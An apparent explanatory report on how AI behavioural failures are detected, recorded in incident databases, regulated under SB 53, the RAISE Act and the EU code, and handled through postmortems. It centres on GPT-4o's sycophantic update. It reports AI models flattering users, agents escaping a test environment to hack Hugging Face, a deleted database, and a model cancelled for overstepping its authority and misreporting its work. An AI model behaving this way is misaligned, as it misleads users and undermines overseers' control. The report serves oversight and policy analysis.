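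OpenAI has not published enough to do this for the April update. It gave its number of weekly users, but not how often the update produced sycophantic answers or how much more often it did so than the previous version. It could still estimate both by running the two versions on a sample of old conversations, if it has kept them.

### Who found it, did it come back, and how close did it come?

A developer can also record who found each failure first. In Microsoft's data, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% of those in other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest. Chen and colleagues note that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Users were often the ones to report bad answers. But the 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own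 engineers, so it does not show how many incidents the company learned about from outside.

For behavioural failures, the more useful figure is the share that a developer's staff or monitoring found before users, journalists or outside researchers did. Users complained first about both the April update and Claude Code, while OpenAI's monitoring caught the problem with o4-mini in June 2025. The share can also mislead, because it would rise if users stopped reporting faults or if the developer counted many trivial ones that its software had found. Listing the share separately for each severity level would help with the second problem.

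Recurrence is a better test of whether the developer corrected the cause. A related measure for ordinary software is DORA's deployment rework rate, the share of releases that were unplanned and made because of an incident. For an AI model, the result depends on what counts as the same failure. Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 and again in March 2026. The servers caused the first decline and the product built around the model caused the second, so the failure recurred by symptom but not by cause. A developer should probably record recurrence by both symptom and cause, because a symptom that keeps returning for new reasons suggests that the developer's tests are missing a class of faults.

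Near misses are failures that someone caught before they did harm. Nash gives an example from the software company GitLab, where an engineer noticed in 2019 that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The team found that a security certificate had expired and that it had lost the key needed to make a replacement. The live service had the same fault and was working only because its existing connections had never been interrupted. Every remedy the team considered meant restarting all the services at once. An average of outage durations would leave this incident out because there was no outage.

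AI developers have near misses too, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled before release. The April 2025 update could have been another if OpenAI had acted on its expert testers' doubts. Fred Hebert, an engineer quoted by Nash, thinks near misses are generally more worth studying than incidents, because nobody is dealing with the consequences or looking for someone to blame.

Nash suggests comparing the number of near misses with the number of actual incidents, but admits that deciding what counts as a near miss may be as hard as defining MTTR. A developer that stopped 20 faulty models before release might have excellent tests or a careless training process. If it recorded which test caught each fault and how close the model was to release, it could begin to distinguish between these explanations.

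## What do AI incident reports show, and what do they leave out?

A developer with three or four serious behavioural failures a year can't tell from its own record which responses work, so researchers use public collections of cases from many companies. Most entries start from a news story. Journalists can usually find out what went wrong and what the company or a court announced afterwards, but rarely when the failure began, how many people it reached, or whether the repair worked.

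### Three public collections

Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database (AIID), usually by linking to a news report. Editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident, meaning an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also relies on people to find and write up cases, but its scope is wider. It can include cases involving a fixed rule, such as Australia's Robodebt calculation, and public controversies.

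The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which has an entry on the PocketOS deletion, relies mainly on software to scan news from around the world, pick out articles about AI incidents and group those about the same event. AIM also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

*AI Incident Reporting*, a review of reporting rules, notes that a voluntary public database doesn't require the developer's input or a resolution to the incident. Editors can therefore list cases that a company would prefer to keep quiet. But an entry can go unchanged for years, whether or not the company has fixed the fault.

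### What people reportedly did about 6,893 incidents

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined the three collections to study how companies, courts and regulators respond to incidents. They started with 9,705 entries (7,027 from AIM, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from AIID) and used only the first news article that the collection linked to each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed every action that someone took after the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more entries. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response.

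The list extends one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 kinds. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine kinds they found in the news reports: investigations, training and support, restrictions on features, limits on use, court action, regulation, payment, restrictions on sale, and denial. These nine made up 36.9% of all labels in AIID, 37.1% in AIAAIC and 41.9% in AIM.

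Those percentages somewhat exaggerate what the earlier list had missed. The list already mentioned rollbacks and emergency shutdowns, for example, as part of incident response. Some responses are also more likely to make the news than others, since a lawsuit is public and a change to a reward signal usually isn't. The table gives the share of entries with each response, and the ranges run from the lowest figure among the three collections to the highest.

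| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation | 30.1–42.8% |
| Incident response and recovery | 27.6–30.8% (AIID and AIAAIC only) |
| Restriction of a system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Payment or a market restriction | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial | 3.3–4.4% |

The model applied the label "Incident Response & Recovery" to 347 entries in AIID and 336 in AIAAIC, or about three incidents in ten. The label covers containing the harm, coordinating the response and restoring safe operation, so it can apply when a company has only contained the problem. The counts therefore don't show how often developers recovered. The model also received no definitions for the 32 labels and had to infer the boundaries between them from their names.

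Two people checked the labels by classifying 300 entries themselves, without seeing the model's choices. Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that two classifiers shared by the number that either had used. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, and the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, although the two people chose exactly the same labels for only 81 of the 300 entries. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 statements extracted in the earlier step with their source articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution, which can make a company's claim read as fact.

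### How the study treats denial

Popchanovska and colleagues track denial separately from other responses because it does nothing to reduce harm. The category, which has 288 labels, covers companies that publicly reject responsibility, dispute that harm occurred or refuse to act, and those that stay silent about a harm they know of. The researchers included it because denial can delay a correction by keeping information from the people who could demand one.

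A company can correct a fault while denying it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with European law, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy until it had fixed several of the violations.

The count of denials is probably too low. News outlets rarely report a company's silence, and under the study's rules, its defence in court counts as court action. OpenAI's court filing on Adam Raine's death, for example, would not count as denial.

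### Reported is not the same as done

Popchanovska and colleagues stress that their data shows what people reportedly did, and that some of these responses may not have happened or may not have worked. One of their cases is CNET, a technology news site that published AI-written articles with factual errors. In January 2023, CNET told staff it would stop using AI to write articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again, so anyone who read only the January news would have recorded the AI as withdrawn.

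Labels can also refer to the wrong system. ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The AIID entry on this case has a label indicating that a system was restricted, but the restriction the article describes is Apple's suspension of its own news summaries in the UK.

Using the first article makes the problem worse for anyone studying recovery, because reporters often write it before recovery happens. An early story about a lawsuit can't include the verdict, and a story about a faulty update may appear before the rollback. The databases often link to later coverage, so other researchers could follow the same incidents for longer. Popchanovska and colleagues suggest doing this to learn whether incidents recur, how long the harm lasts and how long recovery takes.

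Some of the 6,893 entries also describe the same incident, since an event can appear in more than one collection. The 2,803 articles without a response don't show how often companies do nothing. The model found no response in 35% of AIM's articles but only 5% of AIID's. Some of that gap may come from AIM's automated selection, because the model also answered "no response" when an article described no real incident.

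### What a study of recovery would need

A researcher can work out both the detection delay and the exposure from Cloudflare's account of its December 2025 outage. Cloudflare's engineers could write that account because they had the logs.

In the Norwegian case, by comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the entry when ChatGPT first made the false claim or how many people saw it. OpenAI reportedly changed ChatGPT to search current news when it looks for information. That could well help, but the entry contains no test of whether ChatGPT now makes fewer false accusations against other people.

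Incidents that never reach the news are a larger gap. Journalists are unlikely to cover a quick, quiet recovery, such as OpenAI's reversal of the o4-mini update in June 2025, and they can't cover a failure that nobody has noticed. News-based collections therefore tend to miss both the best responses and the longest detection delays, and researchers can't correct for this without knowing how many cases of each kind are missing.

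Operators' own reports, such as those in the VOID collection of software incidents, have a different bias, because companies choose which incidents to write about and have reason to make their response look good. But these reports can include details that no journalist could have discovered. Anthropic, for example, chose to publish that the bug in Claude Code began on 26 March 2026 and that an unrelated experiment hid it from the company's staff.

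### What the new laws require

Governments have begun to require some of this reporting. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, and Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

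All three apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires these developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
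- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

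The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice sets the deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code (METR, 2026). Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

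| Law | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | The developer learns enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

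In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What goes into a report, and who can read it

California's reporting form must have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer may amend its report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires much the same information. Neither law requires the developer to report when it noticed the failure, how many people the failure reached, or what it did in response.

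The EU code requires much more. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to METR, these reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures the developer has taken or recommends. Developers must also tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them. If developers comply, European regulators will have much of the information on recovery that the news-based collections lack.

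The public will see little of what AI incident reports contain. California and Illinois exempt these reports from their public records laws. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Illinois will produce its first such summary by January 2029. In the EU, reports go to the European AI Office, and the EU's code of practice doesn't require developers to publish them.

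There are decent reasons for this secrecy. A report may describe a security flaw that attackers could use, and developers will probably write more frankly for a regulator than for the press. But researchers can't compare recoveries using only an annual total. Regulators could publish details such as the detection delay and type of repair for each incident without naming companies, though they would first have to ask for those details.

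### Failures below the threshold

Most of the behavioural failures that have caused public concern would not be reportable under the state laws. The table applies the laws' definitions to some recent cases, assuming each law was in force at the time and covered the model and the place. The results are judgements based on the laws' wording, and a regulator or court could disagree.

| Failure | State laws | EU code |
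|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | No | Only where it seriously harmed someone |
| Claude Code's decline, spring 2026 | No | No |
| Adam Raine's death | Probably not | Probably, if OpenAI knew of or suspected a causal link |
| Grok's sexualised images | No | Possibly, as a violation of fundamental rights |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
| OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face | Possibly, if they deceived OpenAI to get round its controls | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

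Adam Raine's death is the hardest case under the state laws. SB 53 covers a death caused by "loss of control" of a model but doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4o throughout the months he used it, so it had not lost control in the ordinary sense. The part of SB 53's definition about catastrophic risk doesn't fit his death either. Even if a flattering chatbot seriously injured 60 people over a year in separate conversations, no single incident would have more than 50 victims, and flattery is not among the three kinds of conduct that count.

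A reporting threshold is easier to set for an outage than for harmful behaviour. In December 2023 China proposed that operators report within an hour if critical information infrastructure stopped working for more than 30 minutes, according to *AI Incident Reporting*. Engineers can measure downtime, but a comparable rule for a chatbot would need an agreed rate of harmful answers and a way to measure it that the developer couldn't easily adjust.

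Lawmakers deliberately kept the state laws narrow, to address catastrophes without making developers report every bad answer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A low threshold could also overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. But SB 53 will mostly collect information about rare disasters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy, and says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

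### What a clock that starts at discovery rewards

A deadline that runs from discovery limits how long a developer can wait to report a known incident, but not how long the incident can go unnoticed. Suppose a developer discovers a reportable failure 180 days after it begins. The report would be due by day 195 under California's rule and by day 183 under Illinois's. The shorter deadline brings the report forward by 12 days, or about 6% of the 195 days. Discovering the failure in half the time would bring it forward by 90 days.

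The reporting deadline can discourage a developer from looking for incidents. The more thoroughly it searches its conversations, the more incidents it will find, and each brings a report, questions from officials and perhaps a lawsuit. If it doesn't search, it has nothing to report and misses no deadline. Poor monitoring also makes average recovery time misleading, but here it helps the developer avoid legal trouble as well.

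The wording of these laws makes some difference. A developer in California might argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident until it has established what caused the injury, which could take months if the cause is in dispute. New York and Illinois prevent most of that delay by starting the reporting period once the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) draws the same contrast. But a company that never examines its models' conversations may never form that belief.

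Other parts of the laws discourage developers from ignoring incidents. SB 53 requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can commit to little. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, though officials are only required to review developers' reports. Employees responsible for managing these risks have legal protection if they disclose serious dangers. These measures make it riskier to ignore an incident that staff already suspect, but they do less to uncover incidents that nobody has looked for.

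Lawmakers could instead count the reporting deadline from when a developer should have known about the incident. US consumer product rules already treat a company as knowing what it would have learned by taking reasonable care. For AI models, a regulator would first have to define reasonable monitoring, and there is little agreed practice to draw on. It would be simpler to require every report to include the incident's estimated start date and detection date, and to publish the gap between them.

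### Who can order a correction?

A law can require a developer to report a failure without requiring the developer to fix it. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois law gives officials no power to order a developer to correct or withdraw a model because of an incident, so a company could report a dangerous failure on time and leave the model running. The company might still face lawsuits or action under other laws.

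On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require developers to have plans, checked independently, for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises these proposals, which are not yet law.

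Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, so the Commission might be able to act against a chatbot that manipulates its users even if no single conversation caused a disaster. It would need evidence of a pattern across many conversations, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

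## Do blameless postmortems work for behavioural failures?

Most of what outsiders learn about a behavioural failure comes from the company whose model failed. Reliability engineers try to keep such accounts honest by making them blameless. This works well when an engineer has entered a wrong setting. But a harmful chatbot can also result from a deliberate decision by managers who had heard their staff's doubts, and it is less obvious what a blameless account of that decision should contain.

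### The case against blame

*Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a Kitchen Soap post by John Allspaw, who led technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, describes how blaming engineers for one outage makes another more likely. When managers punish or shame an engineer who contributed to an outage, other engineers stop volunteering details of what they did and saw. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, and faults stay hidden for longer.

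Etsy instead let engineers give a full account without fear of punishment, covering what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. Allspaw reasons that an action must have made sense to the engineer at the time, so investigators need to find out why. He doesn't think this frees the engineers of responsibility, because they have to help prevent the next accident.

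In its chapter on postmortems, Google asks writers to assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had". Google also rewards disclosure. At a staff meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. He received two bonuses that colleagues had nominated him for, and applause from an audience that included the company's founders.

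Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages, but gives no comparison with teams that work differently. In *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker links punishment with hidden incidents and an unwillingness to report them. The argument for blameless postmortems rests mostly on experience and on the reasonable idea that people hide what they expect to be punished for.

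### What aviation protects

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in US aviation have been able to admit mistakes in confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, helps to pay for the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to confess to their employer or to the agency that could penalise them. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists the system's two protections as confidentiality and limited immunity from FAA enforcement. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA says it now generally gets over 10,000 a month.

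According to NASA, the protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found them guilty of another violation in the previous five years. The system does not cover crimes or accidents. If someone reports an accident, NASA passes the report, with the person's name, to the authorities. NASA (2017) also says the system is for learning, not whistleblowing or enforcement.

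The large number of reports shows that people will use a protected channel, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the channel has prevented. A similar system for AI could protect a tester who admitted overlooking a warning sign. It would not cover a launch that had already led to a death. In aviation, a case involving a death would go to separate accident investigators.

### One root cause or several?

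Many companies build their postmortems around root cause analysis, a search for the underlying fault that set off an incident. Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, warns that this can make people less likely to admit mistakes or report problems that could cause future incidents. If an account has to end with one cause, it is easy to name the last person who changed the system. Google's chapter includes a check on whether the root cause was "sufficiently deep", but it also says writers should identify every contributing cause.

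OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why it can be hard to pick a single cause for a failure. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

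To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores by 1.2 points in favour of flattery.

| Changes in the update | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points |
| Any one | 1.8 points |
| Any two | 0.6 points |
| All three | −0.6 points |

A team that tested each change separately would find that training still favoured the honest answer, but all three together would make it favour flattery. Removing any one of them would make training favour the honest answer again, so each could equally be called the root cause. The decision to combine them without a test for sycophancy could also be called the root cause.

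Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, which fits the company's public explanation. But if engineers had corrected only that weight, they would still have had no way to catch the next bad combination.

Causal analysis based on systems theory (CAST) is meant to keep an investigation from stopping too early. Investigators ask why each safeguard, and each person responsible for one, did not prevent the accident. *CAST Analysis of a Google Maps Incident* (Barroso, 2026) compares CAST with root cause analysis, using a case in which Google Maps stayed online but showed wrong names for some US cities. The names came from a census dataset that had passed Google's evaluation. Users reported the errors, and engineers fixed some names by hand before rolling back the data. A root cause analysis could reasonably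 stop at the bad data. Investigators using CAST would also ask why the evaluation passed it and why users were the first to notice, and these questions matter most after a chatbot misbehaves.

### Two accounts of the GPT-4o launch

OpenAI published its postmortem on 2 May 2025, a week after the launch. In the *New York Times* that November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries described how engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Of these, the version called HH stood out.

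| | OpenAI's postmortem | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| User trial | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
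| Decision | OpenAI relied on the users' response, which was "the wrong call" | Performance figures won out over the testers' impressions |

In both accounts, some testers had doubts and the company launched anyway, but the accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI's version suggests a vague unease about tone and style. The newspaper's sources, three of whom described the Slack channel, say the team had named the fault before the launch.

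Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal testing. The employees were speaking months later, when they knew how the launch had turned out, and some may have wanted to distance themselves from it. But OpenAI was writing about its own decision, within a week, and called its explanation of the training an early assessment. Outsiders would need the Slack messages and the record of the launch decision to settle the matter.

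OpenAI's postmortem also doesn't explain why the user figures mattered so much. It lists "usage patterns" among the things that user trials measure, but doesn't mention that HH brought people back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

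Allspaw would call this the "second story" of an accident, which goes beyond what someone did wrong (the first story) to explain why it seemed right to them. At OpenAI, the second story includes how the company had learned to judge its product by whether people came back.

### When someone saw the risk and accepted it

The phrase "what we missed" in the title of OpenAI's postmortem accurately describes the missing sycophancy test and how the changes interacted. But it is a poor description of the launch decision, because OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts and weighed them against the trial results before going ahead.

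Blamelessness can allow for this. Allspaw quotes another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, on what people believe just before an accident. They may think the accident is impossible, or unconnected with what they are doing, or that the likely benefit is well worth the risk. If OpenAI's managers held the last of these beliefs, a useful postmortem would explain how they reached it:

- what they thought could go wrong, and how likely they thought it was
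- what the company expected to gain from launching that week
- who would suffer if they were wrong
- who had the authority to stop the launch, and what would have persuaded that person

The company could answer all of these questions by role, without naming anyone. The answers would probably be less comfortable to publish than a list of missing tests. A pilot who takes a risk is usually exposed to it too, whereas the people who approved HH were unlikely to be harmed by it.

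In OpenAI's defence, the decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked then. A feeling that a model is slightly off is weak evidence, and testers may feel the same about updates that turn out well. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it had little record of how often such doubts proved right. If it had published the testers' views on the earlier updates, outsiders could better judge whether the launch was careless or unlucky.

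The decision also changes who benefits from blamelessness. At Etsy, it protected engineers from managers who might look for a scapegoat, but after a launch like HH's it protects the managers, who also have the most influence over what the company publishes. Dekker notes in his checklist that powerful people tend to think their organisation's system of punishment is fairer than others do, and they may well think the same of a system that spares them.

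### An unauthorised change at xAI

xAI gave a very different kind of explanation in May 2025. On the 14th, Grok began to reply to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this broke its policies and had bypassed its usual review of prompt changes. It named nobody, but it promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. It also undertook to publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock.

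If that account is accurate, the usual assumption of good intentions does not fit, because someone appears to have broken a rule deliberately. Aviation's protection would not cover that either. A company can discipline that person and still ask why one person could change what a public chatbot said to everyone. The checks xAI promised address that question. In its statement, xAI did not explain the person's motive or how they bypassed the review, so readers had to take its central claim on trust.

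Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler after an update restored some outdated instructions. xAI did not blame a rogue employee for that change, so a rule against unauthorised edits might not have stopped it. But in both cases, a few lines of instructions went live before anyone caught what they would make Grok say. Blaming the May incident on one unauthorised act may have made this wider weakness easier to overlook.

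### What victims can ask for

The strongest reason to distrust a blameless account is that the people a model has harmed never agreed to spare engineers punishment in return for candour. They may reasonably want to know who made the decision and what will happen to whoever made it.

Dekker's *Just Culture* distinguishes retributive from restorative accountability. Retributive accountability means asking who broke which rule and what the consequence should be. Restorative accountability means asking who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it. The retributive questions are of little help with GPT-4o. OpenAI's published guidance discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not made it a reason to block a launch, so it would be hard to say that anyone broke a rule by approving HH.

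The restorative questions are more useful. According to Dekker's checklist, the people first harmed by an incident may need information, restitution and reassurance that it won't happen again, and they should have a chance to tell their story. In its postmortem, OpenAI offered the public information and some reassurance but no restitution, and there is no sign that the people HH harmed had any say in it. A company can leave individual blame out of a postmortem and still state what it owes the people harmed.

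Lawsuits make candid postmortems harder. OpenAI described its decision as "the wrong call" almost four months before Adam Raine's parents sued, and lawyers for any HH user can now quote those words. Many US courts have ruled that the legal protection for later repairs does not cover a company's written analysis of what went wrong. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to publish its new tests and say little about who knew what. That is a serious loss, because other developers most need to learn the reasons for a bad decision.

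Aviation reduces the conflict by splitting the work between different bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of US air accidents, while courts decide who pays. US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. For AI, lawmakers could protect what employees tell safety investigators in confidence but leave test results, launch records and conversation logs available to the courts. Families could then still use those records as evidence even if a company had also used them in a postmortem.

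Independent investigators would also help with the bias in companies' own accounts, which USENIX noted even as it welcomed the VOID database. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published a detailed report in late August 2026. METR was closer to an accident investigator than anything used for the GPT-4o launch, but it worked at OpenAI's invitation, whereas the NTSB can investigate without an airline's permission and can compel witnesses and documents.

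### Three dismissals

About a month after METR's report, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

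ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but gave no specifics. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

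The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, though their accounts differ in detail.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The letter says the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on.
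- Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and took sensitive details out of material before sharing it.

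The three researchers also deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra models to the press. Outsiders can't determine who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or private details about the researchers, and companies need to protect confidential information. The researchers know what they did, but may not know everything that OpenAI considered.

Even so, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking. OpenAI's remaining staff know, when deciding whether to talk to an outside investigator, that the company fired METR's main technical contact and that he blames his firing on his conversations with METR. In their letter, the researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That is their impression, not a survey result, but Allspaw's account of blame would predict this reaction even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

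Wang's account is perhaps the most relevant to blamelessness because, if it is accurate, she reported her own mistake almost at once, which is what blameless postmortems are meant to encourage. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed the details.

A just culture can include dismissal, but it needs a clear boundary between honest mistakes and misconduct, and people who can apply it fairly. Dekker asks who gets to draw that line, and also "If you fire someone, what have you fixed?" OpenAI could address part of this by publishing rules for what staff may tell outside investigators, as the letter requests. It could also let someone independent review the dismissals in confidence, which would protect its secrets and give remaining staff a better reason to trust the outcome than either side's public statements do.

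### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI promised sycophancy tests and said that behavioural problems, including deception, could block a release. It had met the first commitment by August, when its GPT-5 safety report included sycophancy scores.

The pressure behind the original decision continued. In his October 2025 message about daily users, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and said OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". After a postmortem, a company can add a test to its launch process much more easily than it can change what it rewards.

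The clearest sign that the promise had some effect came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due for release in October, Pearl reports, and was more persistent, which customers would have wanted. But Ha (2026) writes in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

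Behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, at least sometimes. This is progress from April 2025, when the company's launch-blocking safety tests were mostly about malicious users. It is less clear that the postmortem caused the change. By September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and executives from AI companies were due to discuss regulation in Washington the day after the cancellation became public. Those events would have given the company strong reasons to be careful even without the GPT-4o postmortem. GPT-6 Astra was also already on sale, and OpenAI said other new models were coming soon, so cancelling this one may not have hurt the company much.

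Several scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, but with reservations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argues that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warns that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but notes that OpenAI has not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

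Cancelling a release also protects only the people who would have used the model. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so cancelling a release would not have stopped them. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether its own staff can still use GPT-6.1 Astra.

In 2025, OpenAI promised to act on testers' doubts even when the measurements looked good, as they had with HH. This is the most demanding part of its promise, and it remains largely untested in public. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse on the measurements, so a closer test would be a model that passes its evaluations and brings more users back each day, but that experienced testers dislike. If OpenAI held such a model back, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company or its staff told them.
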